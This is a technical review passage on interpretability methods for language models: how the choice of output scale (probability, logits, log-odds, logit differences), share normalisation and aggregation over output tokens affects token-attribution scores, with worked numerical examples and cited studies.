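Researchers have debated whether to use logits or probabilities for image classifiers, where the two are called pre-softmax and post-softmax scores. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, partly because of the shared shift and partly because of how classifiers learn. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so the gradient of that log-probability captures the entire effect of an input on the loss, while capturing the same effect with logits requires the gradients of all the logits. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same kind of loss, so this argument also applies to them.

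The main objection to using probabilities is that when a classifier is almost certain, the gradient of the probability is close to zero for every part of the input, so a heatmap drawn from it may show little. Lerma and Lucas therefore accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. They recommend probabilities for Integrated Gradients, which they expect to suffer less because it also collects gradients from points where the model is still uncertain. They also tried log-probabilities, which with few exceptions gave heatmaps much like those from probabilities.

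*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse pattern. Grad-CAM-type methods did better on probabilities, and Integrated Gradients-type methods did better on logits. For methods that use plain gradients, neither quantity was consistently better. The two works judge attributions by different standards, since the first reasons mainly from the formulas and the second measures performance on a benchmark. Together they don't show that either logits or probabilities are the right choice for every method, and neither work tests language models.

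### The case for log-odds

In its original form, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response and uses the model's weights as the scores. It uses log-odds because a linear model can predict any number and log-odds can take any value, making them a more natural target than probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses log-odds for the same reason.

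In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both lowered the log-odds by roughly the sum of their separate effects. The linear model described this well after only 32 random removals. When effects add up like this, a sentence has about the same effect whichever other sentences are present, so a single number is a fair summary of its effect.

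This is a practical advantage and doesn't make a log-odds score the true measure of importance. Shapley values sum to the total change on every scale, whether or not the separate effects add up to it, so they don't need a scale that suits a linear fit. The advantage is also small for a long response, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and is usually tiny. The log-odds and log-probability of a tiny probability are almost the same.

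In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether an AI agent would complete a programming task from twelve features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps and the share of steps with errors, and used SHAP to attribute the predicted log-odds of success. Step counts and error shares have different units, but their scores are all contributions to the same log-odds, so the researchers could compare one run's scores with another's.

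However, attributing probability would also have given the scores a common unit, because it too is a single quantity. The advantage of log-odds is that a feature's score need not shrink merely because the classifier is already confident. Banerjee and Raichura also compared only the proportions among the twelve scores, using a similarity measure that ignores their overall size.

### Differences between two logits

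Subtracting one logit from another cancels the shared shift and the log-normaliser:

$$z_k - z_m = \log p_k - \log p_m = \log\frac{p_k}{p_m}$$

The difference between two tokens' logits depends only on their relative probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 between two names that could complete a sentence. A difference of 3.5 makes one name about 33 times as likely as the other. Attribution scores for a logit difference are often called contrastive, because they explain why the model favoured one token over a particular alternative.

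Much of the case for logit differences comes from activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy the output of one internal component from the first run into the second, and measure how the answer changes. This method scores parts of the network rather than parts of the input, but like token attribution, it needs a number to represent the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because a transformer largely adds up the outputs of its components before it computes the logits. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but its effect on the probability depends on the outputs of all the other components. They say that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

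This argument applies less well to input tokens, because a token's influence passes through every layer and interacts with the other tokens on the way. Their other argument applies more directly. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", many things in the text suggest that a name comes next. If they raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, they cancel out in the difference between the two logits, and what remains explains why the model chose "Mary".

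*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two scales on GPT-2 small (2019), using sentences of this kind. Earlier work had found two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that made the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored the original output of one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

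In the changed prompt, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, so measuring by probability missed that head, while measuring by logit difference found both. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the probability to 0.0005, and measuring by probability then missed both heads.

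A low base value hides negative evidence in input attribution too, but it affects Shapley values less. Their average includes the larger drops that a word causes after other words have raised the probability, as "not" does after "France" in the earlier example.

The choice of scale also reversed a ranking in this study. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts and the larger GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda disrupted the subject of each prompt, such as the name of a landmark, and then restored activations at each of its tokens. When they disrupted the subject with random noise, the effects of restoring its last token summed to 1.74 times those of restoring its middle tokens on the probability scale, but only 0.77 times on the logit-difference scale. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token had the larger effect on both scales, but by less on the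 logit-difference scale.

### The price of choosing an alternative

A logit difference requires a second token, and the scores depend on which one the analyst picks. In the three-token example, the input number that raised the logits of "City" and "Times" equally has a gradient of 0 if the alternative is "Times" and 1 if it is "Hall". Both are correct, since the first measures the input's effect on "City" relative to "Times" and the second measures its effect relative to "Hall". As Nguyen notes, Yin and Neubig found in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) that explaining a token against an alternative gives different and more interpretable scores than explaining it alone.

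Multiple-choice questions and pairs of names supply an obvious alternative, but free text usually doesn't. Although an analyst could use the second most probable token, that might be a contradictory answer for one output and a synonym or a different spelling for another. Scores computed against a synonym do little to explain why the model expressed that meaning.

A logit difference can also grow when a change merely damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such damage tends to even out the model's predictions. If the model strongly favoured the wrong answer beforehand, the damage lowers that answer's probability, which looks like support for the right one. They advise checking each token's logit or log-probability separately and computing several measures before trusting any of them. Where the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

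Log-odds compare the output token with all the others together, so they don't require picking one alternative. However, they lose the detail that contrastive scores were meant to preserve. A word that favours "City" over "Times" may receive the same score as a word that favours "City" over "Hall".

### Attributing the whole set of probabilities

*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) attributes the complete list of probabilities rather than choosing a single token. Each input feature receives its own list, called a Shapley composition. The method combines these lists using Aitchison geometry, in which "adding" two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to 1.

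Suppose the base probabilities of three output tokens are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the only input word has the composition 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Multiplying each base probability by the matching entry gives 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives final probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The word triples the first token's probability relative to each of the others and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. A word with no effect would have three equal entries.

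Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the logarithm of the ratio between two entries in a word's composition is the word's Shapley value for the corresponding logit difference. One composition contains the contrastive scores for every pair of output tokens, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them. With a vocabulary of 200,000, however, each input token would receive 200,000 numbers, and reducing them to a single score again requires choosing a contrast.

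## Turning scores into shares for each output token

Even on the same output scale, the scores for two output tokens can differ in size merely because the tokens have different base values or final probabilities. Researchers therefore often rescale each output token's scores before comparing them with another token's. Most rescaling rules divide the scores by a total for that output token, but the total differs from rule to rule.

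### Five rules applied to the same scores

Suppose the prompt contains the input tokens "Italy", "capital" and "city", and the model answers "It is Rome". The input tokens have probability scores of 0.40, 0.10 and −0.10 for the output token "Rome". Their scores for "is", which was almost certain after "It", are 0.004, −0.003 and 0.003.

As before, $P$ is the sum of the positive scores and $-Q$ is the sum of the negative scores. The absolute total $P+Q$ is 0.60 for "Rome" and 0.010 for "is". The total change $P-Q$ is 0.40 for "Rome" and 0.004 for "is".

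| Rule | Formula | Range | "Rome" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed share | $\phi_i/(P+Q)$ | −1 to 1 | 0.67, 0.17, −0.17 | 0.40, −0.30, 0.30 |
| Clamped share | $\max(\phi_i, 0)/P$ | 0 to 1 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.57, 0, 0.43 |
| Division by the total change | $\phi_i/(P-Q)$ | Unlimited | 1, 0.25, −0.25 | 1, −0.75, 0.75 |
| Division by the largest score | $\phi_i/\max_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert$ | −1 to 1 | 1, 0.25, −0.25 | 1, −0.75, 0.75 |
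| Rank | Position from highest score to lowest | 1 to $n$ | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

Parcalabescu and Frank use the signed share in CC-SHAP, their measure of whether a model's answer and its explanation depend on the same parts of the input. The shares keep their signs, and their absolute values always sum to 1. CC-SHAP averages the shares over the output tokens, then compares the averages for the answer and the explanation by cosine similarity. Without the division into shares, tokens with large totals would dominate each average. If the answer and the explanation were one token each, the division would not change the result, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of each list.

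The blog post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* uses clamped shares, setting negative scores to zero and making the rest sum to 1. Its author wanted to make scores more comparable across models and to compute their entropy, which requires non-negative numbers that sum to 1. In a footnote, the author calls the clamping "somewhat unprincipled" and adds that negative values were uncommon in that data.

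Where negative scores are common, clamping discards much of the information. In the earlier example of "The capital of France is not", the scores for "Paris" were 0.41 for "France" and −0.38 for "not". Clamping turns them into shares of 1 and 0, as if "not" had no effect. Entropy doesn't require clamping, because dividing each absolute score by the sum of the absolute scores also gives shares that sum to 1, here 0.52 and 0.48. For "Rome", the entropy is 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with clamped shares and 0.87 nats with shares of the absolute scores. Clamped shares are also undefined for an output token with no positive scores.

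Dividing each score by the total change gives the fraction of the rise that each input token supplied. These signed fractions sum to 1, but individual fractions can be very large when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For "France" and "not", they are about 14 and −13 because the total change is only 0.03. If the total change is negative, the signs flip. Scores of −0.40, −0.10 and 0.10 give 1, 0.25 and −0.25, the same fractions as for "Rome", even though the input lowered the output's probability. Dividing by the absolute value of the total change keeps the original signs, but the fractions can still be very large.

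*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the same kind of division to test attributions for models that read images and text. The test removes input tokens in order of their scores and records how likely the original output remains. It then rescales each likelihood by the difference between the output's likelihood with the intact input and with the fully perturbed input. The resulting curves can also move in the wrong direction. The test corrects this with a running minimum or maximum, but no similar correction exists for a list of scores.

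Dividing by the largest score gives the same numbers in the table as dividing by the total change, but only because the two happen to be equal for both output tokens. Its main use is in heatmaps, where it gives the most important input token the strongest colour, so a heatmap for "is" would look as vivid as one for "Rome". The results have no fixed sum, so they are not really shares.

### Ranks

Ranking the scores discards their sizes. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, argue that ranks are better than cosine similarity for comparing an answer's attributions with an explanation's. Their collection covers more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama 3 models. One of their attribution methods is LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly perturbed inputs.

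Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer from Llama 3.1 8B on a set of commonsense questions. With LIME, the rank correlation between answer and explanation averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best, while the cosine similarity went only from 0.077 to 0.087. They conclude that ranks separate good explanations from bad ones more clearly, and they attribute the narrow range of the cosine to its sensitivity to the scale of the scores. "Scale" here must mean the relative sizes of the scores within a list, since multiplying a whole list by a constant leaves its cosine similarity unchanged.

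A wider range is useful if it reflects real differences between explanations, but noise also widens it. Suppose two output tokens both depend almost entirely on the same input token out of 100, and the other 99 scores are random noise. The cosine similarity would be close to 1, but the average rank correlation would be only 0.03, because the important token supplies just one of the 100 ranks. For long prompts in which few tokens matter, rank correlation over all the tokens mostly compares noise.

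Analysts also have to say whether they rank signed or absolute scores. In the table, the ranks of the signed scores for "Rome" and "is" have a correlation of 0.5. With absolute scores, "capital" and "city" tie for both output tokens, and the correlation is 1.

### What rescaling removes

Division by the absolute total removes any positive factor that all the scores for one output token have in common. If every score $\phi_i$ becomes $c\phi_i$, with $c > 0$, then

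$$\frac{c\,\phi_i}{\sum_j |c\,\phi_j|} = \frac{c\,\phi_i}{c\sum_j |\phi_j|} = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The factor cancels in the other three divisions too, and ranks don't depend on it. Replacing $v$ with $cv + d$ multiplies every Shapley value by $c$, so shares are the same whether probability is a fraction or a percentage, and whether logarithms are to base $e$ or base 2.

For methods that use only the gradient at the real input, the scores for probability, log-probability and log-odds differ only by a factor that is the same for every input token, so the shares are identical on all three scales. For Shapley values, the factor is at best roughly the same for every input token.

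Suppose one word adds 3 units of log-odds and another adds 1, regardless of which is added first. The table gives their Shapley values on the probability scale for three starting points.

| Starting log-odds | Scores | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.182 and 0.081 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.352 and 0.130 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| +3 | 0.031 and 0.016 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

The stronger word's score varies by a factor of eleven, but its share varies only from 0.67 to 0.73. On the log-odds scale, its share would be 0.75 for every starting probability. So when the evidence is this simple, shares remove most of the effect of the starting probability, which is a strong argument for using them.

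When input tokens interact more strongly, shares can depend heavily on the output scale. In the earlier example of three input tokens whose order changed with the scale, token *a*'s share is 19% for probability, 41% for log-probability and 29% for log-odds. Dividing the scores afterwards can't correct this, because the scores on the three scales don't differ by a common factor.

Shares also remove information about how much the input mattered. If the scores for "Rome" had been 0.004, 0.001 and −0.001, its shares would be the same, although the prompt would have raised its probability by 0.4 percentage points instead of 40. Comparing shares between output tokens can also reverse the order of the effects. The share of "city" is larger in absolute value for "is" (0.30) than for "Rome" (0.17), but "city" had an effect about 33 times smaller on the probability of "is".

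### Small totals magnify noise

The estimation error in a score doesn't shrink just because the total is small. Suppose each of the six scores in the example may be off by up to 0.003, but the errors for each output token cancel, so the scores still sum to the total change. The signed share of "Italy" for "Rome" then lies between 0.66 and 0.67. For "is", it can lie anywhere from 0.10 to 1.00, so "Italy" could be a minor influence on "is" or the only one. The shares of 0.40, −0.30 and 0.30 for "is" are therefore practically uninformative.

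The assumption that the errors cancel is realistic. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes how a widely used regression estimator of Shapley values forces the estimates to sum to the total change. Computing that total takes only two runs of the model, one with every token present and one with every token absent, so it has no sampling error if the value function is not random.

Sampling error biases the absolute total upwards. An input token with no real effect still gets a small positive or negative estimate, and the absolute value of that estimate adds to the denominator. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, each such token adds about $0.8\sigma$ on average. Two hundred irrelevant tokens with a standard deviation of 0.003 would add about 0.48. That would raise the absolute total for "Rome" from 0.60 to about 1.08 and lower the share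 of "Italy" from 0.67 to about 0.37, even though the model's use of "Italy" had not changed.

Clamped shares have the same problem at about half the size, because only the positive errors count. Dividing by the total change avoids it, and dividing by the largest score mostly avoids it as long as one real effect is much larger than the noise. Either method therefore suits a long prompt with a few important tokens, provided that the total change isn't close to zero.

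### The denominator depends on what counts as input

A share is a fraction of the attribution given to the eligible inputs, so it changes when the analyst admits or excludes tokens. Nguyen measured the size of this effect with the same model and questions as in the comparison of output scales. When every preceding token was eligible, the absolute total divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of the absolute total |
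|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens, which mark the turns of the conversation | 36% |
| Text the model had already generated | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

Much of the chat template's share fell on the text's opening marker, which absorbs attribution but carries no content. With the same scores, leaving the generated text out of the denominator would raise the question's share from 25% to 35%. Leaving out the chat template as well would raise it to 71%.

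Removing tokens from the denominator doesn't change the order of the remaining ones, but recomputing the scores can. When Nguyen held the generated text fixed and scored only the prompt tokens, their new ranking correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and the top five overlapped by 56%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating a small prompt share as proof that the prompt hardly mattered, even for a word like "Aires" after "Buenos".

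The same difficulty arises when a researcher adds text, such as "Why?" after the model's answer, to obtain an explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank note that the raw scores depend on this added text, and they normalise over the original input tokens alone. The shares for the answer and the explanation then refer to the same tokens, as a comparison requires, but they no longer reflect how much the added text contributed. Suppose that, for one word of the explanation, the question's three words score 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and "Why?" scores 0.36. The question's first word has a share of 0.50 if the denominator includes only the question, and 0.05 if it also includes "Why?".

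Another option is to treat the added text as always present, which changes the scores themselves. For example, a word of the explanation might have a probability of 0.01 with neither the question nor "Why?" present, 0.02 with the question alone, 0.05 with "Why?" alone and 0.45 with both. If "Why?" is eligible, the question's Shapley value is the average of the increases from adding the question without "Why?" (0.01) and with it (0.40), or about 0.21. If "Why?" is always present, the question's score is 0.40, because the question no longer splits the joint effect with "Why?".

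The way an analyst divides the input can also affect the denominator. For models that read images, Parcalabescu and Frank divide the summed absolute scores of the text tokens by those of the text and image tokens together. If two neighbouring parts of an image have opposite effects, these cancel when the parts form one patch, but both count when the parts are separate. Dividing the image more finely can therefore increase its share, as can the additional sampling noise. To treat text and image fairly, Parcalabescu and Frank used more and smaller patches for longer texts, so that both had similar numbers of tokens. This removes the most obvious imbalance, but a patch and a word may still not be equivalent units. Admoni and colleagues instead leave out punctuation and formatting marks to reduce noise.

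### Reporting the totals

Printing the totals next to the shares easily restores the lost magnitude. A reader who sees 0.010 beside the shares for "is" will give them less weight than those for "Rome", and multiplying a signed share by the absolute total recovers the original score. The total change is also worth reporting, because the two totals together show how much the positive and negative effects cancelled. $P$ is half their sum, and $Q$ is half their difference (the absolute total minus the total change).

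Totals don't make noisy shares reliable, so it also makes sense to set a minimum total below which an output token gets no shares. Parcalabescu and Frank included such a check in CC-SHAP because the division could turn an explanation token's near-zero input contributions into large values and distort the average. They describe such cases as very rare in their data.

The standard error of the scores is a natural basis for the minimum. If the scores of $n$ input tokens were pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, their absolute total would average about $0.8n\sigma$. For three tokens and a standard deviation of 0.003, that is 0.007, so the absolute total of 0.010 for "is" is barely distinguishable from noise. The 0.60 for "Rome" is more than 80 times the noise level. Many of the output tokens below the minimum will be words that were nearly certain given the text before them, so the excluded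 tokens are not a random sample, and a study should report how many it left out and what they were.

Nguyen avoids a cut-off when measuring how far the scores from Integrated Gradients fall short of the total change. He adds up the gaps for all the output tokens and divides by the sum of the sizes of their total changes. Suppose the gap is 0.002 for both "Rome" and "is", which is 0.5% of the total change for "Rome" and 50% for "is". Averaging these percentages gives about 25%, while Nguyen's method gives about 1%. Output tokens with tiny changes can no longer inflate the result, but they also have almost no influence on it.

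### Error bars from repeated sampling

Covert and Lee estimate the error in a set of Shapley values by computing several independent estimates from smaller samples, then scaling down the variation among them to account for the full sample's size. They suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

For "Rome", that gap is 0.50, so a standard deviation of 0.003 is below the limit of 0.005. For "is", the gap is 0.007, so the limit is 0.00007. Meeting it would take about 1,800 times as many samples. Covert and Lee also found that pairing each random subset with its complement made the estimator about nine times faster on average, but they tested models for tabular data, and a ninefold gain would be far too small here. The extra samples would also not be worthwhile for someone who only wanted to know whether the prompt affected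 "is" very much.

*SIM-Shapley* (2025) likewise decides when to stop by comparing the largest standard error with the span of the scores. The software package *shapr* (2025) estimates the standard deviations by bootstrapping, recomputing the scores from random resamples of the subsets already evaluated. It adapts Covert and Lee's rule to many predictions by taking the median across them, so the set can pass even if up to half of the predictions miss the target. If this rule were applied to the output tokens of an answer, the tokens most likely to miss the target undetected would be those with the smallest spans, whose shares are the least reliable.

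Error bars for shares should come from recomputing the shares in each repeated estimate. Dividing a score's standard error by the absolute total isn't enough when the total is small, because the total varies along with the score. These error bars measure only sampling error, so they won't widen if the choice of base value or output scale distorts every estimate in the same way.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for analysts who need only the ranking. They check whether the highest-ranked features really have the highest scores, given the sampling error in each estimate. If the errors are independent and each score has a standard deviation of 0.003, "Italy" leads "capital" by about 70 standard errors for the output token "Rome", but it leads "city" by only a quarter of a standard error for the output token "is". Rerunning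 the estimator could easily change the order for "is".

Goldwasser and Hooker also warn against drawing more samples until an ordinary test becomes significant, because each repeat of the test adds another chance of a false result. They provide a modified test that stays valid however often it is repeated, so analysts can keep sampling until the ranking is clear.

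## Combining scores over an output of many tokens

For a six-token answer, each input token has six scores, one for each output token. To find which words of the prompt led to the answer as a whole, an analyst has to combine each input token's six scores into one. The usual methods can give different results for which word mattered most, mainly because they weight the output tokens differently.

### Averaging shares or adding scores

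Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Peru, and the model answers "Lima" followed by a full stop. The prompt raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.10 to 0.90 and that of the full stop from 0.95 to 0.99. The two input tokens under study, "Peru" and "capital", have these scores:

| | "Peru" | "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "Lima" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Score for the full stop | 0.01 | 0.03 |
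| Mean of the shares | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the summed scores | 0.73 | 0.27 |

"Peru" has a share of 0.75 for "Lima" and 0.25 for the full stop, while "capital" has shares of 0.25 and 0.75, so both average 0.50. Adding each word's raw scores first gives 0.61 for "Peru" and 0.23 for "capital", and dividing these by their sum gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27.

Averaging the shares gives the full stop the same weight as "Lima". Adding the scores before computing shares weights each output token by its absolute total, so "Lima" gets 95% of the weight (0.80 out of 0.84).

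The summed scores explain the sum of the output tokens' probabilities. This sum is the number of tokens the model would be expected to guess correctly if it guessed each in turn, always seeing the correct text up to that point. The prompt raised the sum by 0.84, of which "Peru" contributed 0.61. The mean of the shares describes how the attribution divides for an average output token, however much the prompt affected it. It suits an analyst who doesn't want a few strongly affected tokens to decide the result. But in a twenty-token sentence that names the city once, the name gets only 5% of the weight in the mean. Much of the rest may go to nearly certain words, whose small totals make their shares noisy.

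Parcalabescu and Frank use the mean of signed shares in CC-SHAP. In later work on models that take images as input, they defend the mean as fair because they expect all output tokens to be equally important. They say it worked rather well in their experiments, but they could not certify that it was better than other options.

It is hard to expect "Lima" and a full stop to be equally important. Additivity allows Shapley values to be averaged over combined games, such as the two halves of a football match. That example fits raw scores better than shares, since a half with six goals counts for more than a half with one. Dividing each half's goals into shares first would make the halves count equally.

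### The log-probability of the whole output

Because the probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the output before token $t$. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so adding an input token's log-probability scores for all the output tokens gives exactly its score for the whole output. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, used this property to include PartitionSHAP in a comparison of methods for explaining whole outputs. PartitionSHAP scores each output token separately, so they added up its scores.

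Captum, an open-source library of attribution tools, also attributes the whole output's log-probability by default when it perturbs a language model's prompt. It keeps the output text fixed and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Some methods also return scores for each output token, but LIME and KernelSHAP return scores only for the whole output.

On this scale, output tokens that would be very improbable without the prompt get the most weight. "Lima" adds 2.2 to the total change and the full stop adds 0.04. A rare surname whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred would add 9.2, over four times as much as "Lima".

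Captum can attribute probability instead, but the whole-output score is then based on the product of the token probabilities. An answer of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has an overall probability of about 0.000014, so its scores are very small. The whole-output scores also no longer equal the sums of the scores for the separate tokens.

Another Captum option lets the user skip uninteresting tokens in a supplied output, such as special markers. The code deletes these tokens before it computes any probabilities. If a user skipped "is" and "the", the model would have to predict the remaining words from a text with those words missing. It would be safer to score the complete output and then choose among the token scores.

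### Allowing for length

A longer output usually has a lower log-probability and more tokens that the prompt can affect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore divide the log-probability by the number of output tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Within one output, this divides every score by the same number, so the shares and ranks of the input tokens don't change. The division matters only when an analyst compares the sizes of scores between outputs.

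Suppose the word "Peru" adds 2 to the log-probability of "Lima" and has no effect on any other output token. Its summed score is 2 whether the answer has five tokens or fifty, but its length-normalised score is 0.4 in the short answer and 0.04 in the long one. If "Peru" instead adds 0.1 to the log-probability of every output token, its summed score is 0.5 in the short answer and 5 in the long one, while its length-normalised score is 0.1 in both. Summed scores grow when an input affects more output tokens, and length-normalised scores shrink when the output contains more tokens that the input doesn't affect. An analyst comparing a one-line answer with a paragraph of explanation has to decide which effect is less of a problem, or report both scores.

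### Giving output tokens unequal weights

A weighted mean of the shares includes most of these choices as special cases. If $r_{i,t}$ is input token $i$'s signed share for output token $t$, its combined score is

$$c_i = \sum_t w_t\, r_{i,t}$$

with weights $w_t$ that sum to 1. Equal weights give the plain mean. Weights proportional to the absolute totals give the summed raw scores, apart from a constant factor.

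Weights could also be proportional to the size of each output token's total change. Nguyen weighted output tokens this way when measuring the errors of Integrated Gradients. Sampling error does not inflate these weights, as it does the absolute total. But they are close to zero for an output token whose strong positive and negative scores cancel. In the earlier example of "The capital of France is not", the scores for "Paris" had an absolute total of 0.79 but a total change of only 0.03, so weighting by total change would give "Paris" less weight than the full stop after "Lima".

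An analyst can also score only the content words, or only the part of the output that states the answer. For "Lima" and the full stop, scoring only "Lima" gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, close to the result of adding first. This method is easy to explain and removes many of the nearly certain tokens. However, standard lists of function words often include "not", which can reverse an answer's meaning. An analyst could also choose tokens to get a desired result, so the analyst should choose them before seeing the scores.

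### Averaging before or after taking absolute values

An input token may raise the probability of one output token and lower that of another. If its signed shares for the two are +0.1 and −0.1, they average to zero, while their absolute values average to 0.1.

The signed average shows whether the input favoured the output on balance. The average of the absolute values shows how much it affected the output tokens in either direction. An input can have scores of opposite signs without both supporting and opposing the answer. For example, the word "capital" could raise the probability of "Lima" but lower that of an opening "It", because the word makes the model more likely to answer with the name alone. The negative score for "It" would then concern only the wording of the answer.

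The difference grows with the length of the output. Suppose one input token has a share of +0.1 or −0.1 for each output token, with the sign varying at random, and another always has a share of +0.05. For a single output token, the first input's share is twice the second's in absolute value. Over 25 output tokens, the first input's signed shares largely cancel, and their average has a typical absolute value of 0.016, about a third of the second input's 0.05. The model's use of each input at each step is the same for both output lengths.

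Parcalabescu and Frank average the signed shares over the output, take absolute values, and then add these up separately for the text tokens and the image patches. If the image's contributions change sign more often than the text's, a longer output will lower the image's measured part. Using equal numbers of image patches and text tokens doesn't correct this, because the effect comes from the output's length.

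Taking absolute values first avoids the cancellation but also prevents random errors from cancelling. Two hundred irrelevant input tokens would then keep positive averages however long the output was. With signed averages, their errors would shrink as the output grew, if the errors for different output tokens were independent. Computing both averages takes little computation, and a large gap between them identifies inputs whose scores change sign across output tokens.

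### Scoring the similarity of whole texts

Some methods score the prompt against the response as a whole, rather than against each of its tokens. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), for example, estimates Shapley values for the contribution of a prompt's words or phrases to the model's response. It uses random sampling to reduce computation, and reports that the results agree better with human judgement than those of earlier methods.

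If the provider doesn't disclose probabilities, an analyst can remove part of the prompt, let the model write a new response and measure how similar it is to the original. This still requires a way to turn two texts into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call such a function a scalarizer, and their method, MExGen, works with several of them:

- The cosine similarity compares embeddings of the two texts.
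- BERTScore matches the words of the two texts using the embeddings of a language model called BERT.
- BARTScore is based on how probable another language model finds the original response after reading the new one. A similar measure uses a summarisation model.
- The entailment score is the log-odds, according to a separate model, that the new response follows from the original.

They compared the resulting rankings of the input with each other and with those from the length-normalised log-probability of the original response. One test attributed news summaries generated by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, and the other attributed Flan-T5-Large's answers to questions about a passage.

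| Rank correlation between | Summaries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two text-based measures | 0.68 to 0.95 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| A text-based measure and log-probability | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.47 |

Replacing log-probability with a text comparison therefore changes the ranking of the input's parts far more than replacing one text comparison with another. One likely reason is that a response can stay the same while its probability falls. If removing a sentence lowers a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, a model that always writes the most probable token will still write that token. The texts are then identical, so a text comparison gives the removed sentence a score of zero, although the token's log-probability fell by 0.55. The model may also switch to a new wording with the same meaning, in which case the original text can become improbable while the two texts still count as very similar.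 Similarity measures can also miss small changes that matter, such as a dose of 50 mg in place of 5 mg.

To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the input first and measured how much the response changed. A ranking generally did best when they measured the change with the same scalarizer that produced the ranking, so this kind of test can't show which scalarizer is right. The log-probability rankings also did well when the test used other measures, and the researchers recommend log-probability where it is available.

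Most people in their user study preferred the opposite. In the study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared explanations of summaries, drawn from ten examples. The BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced the summary according to 57% of participants, while 35% chose the log-probability version. But the participants couldn't see the model's probabilities, so they may have favoured highlights that visibly matched the summary's words. Such matches are useful in an explanation but are not evidence that the model relied on those words.

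### Generated text is also an input

The text a model has already written helps determine the rest of its answer. In Nguyen's test described earlier, that text received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. These figures measure how much the available tokens helped the model predict the next token.

Nguyen illustrates the difference with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", most of the attribution falls on "Le chien est", since those words show that a French adjective should come next. If only the prompt tokens can receive attribution and the generated words stay fixed, "black" scores highest. Someone tracing where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the prompt-only scores, while the scores that include generated words would suit a study of how the model continues a sentence.

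Adding the prompt's scores for each output token gives its effect on the log-probability of the whole output, even though each score is computed with the earlier generated text held fixed. In "Buenos Aires", the question gets a high score for "Buenos" and almost none for "Aires", and the sum is its effect on the whole name. Scores computed this way can miss the prompt's influence when the analyst wants to explain only the end of a long output. After several steps of written arithmetic, the final answer may depend almost entirely on the previous line, so the prompt gets a low score for the answer even though it supplied the numbers for the calculation.

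### Passing attribution back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE for such cases. CAGE starts with any attribution method that can score the influence of all earlier text on each generated token, and turns these scores into clamped shares. It then passes each generated token's share back to the tokens that influenced it, until all the attribution has reached the prompt.

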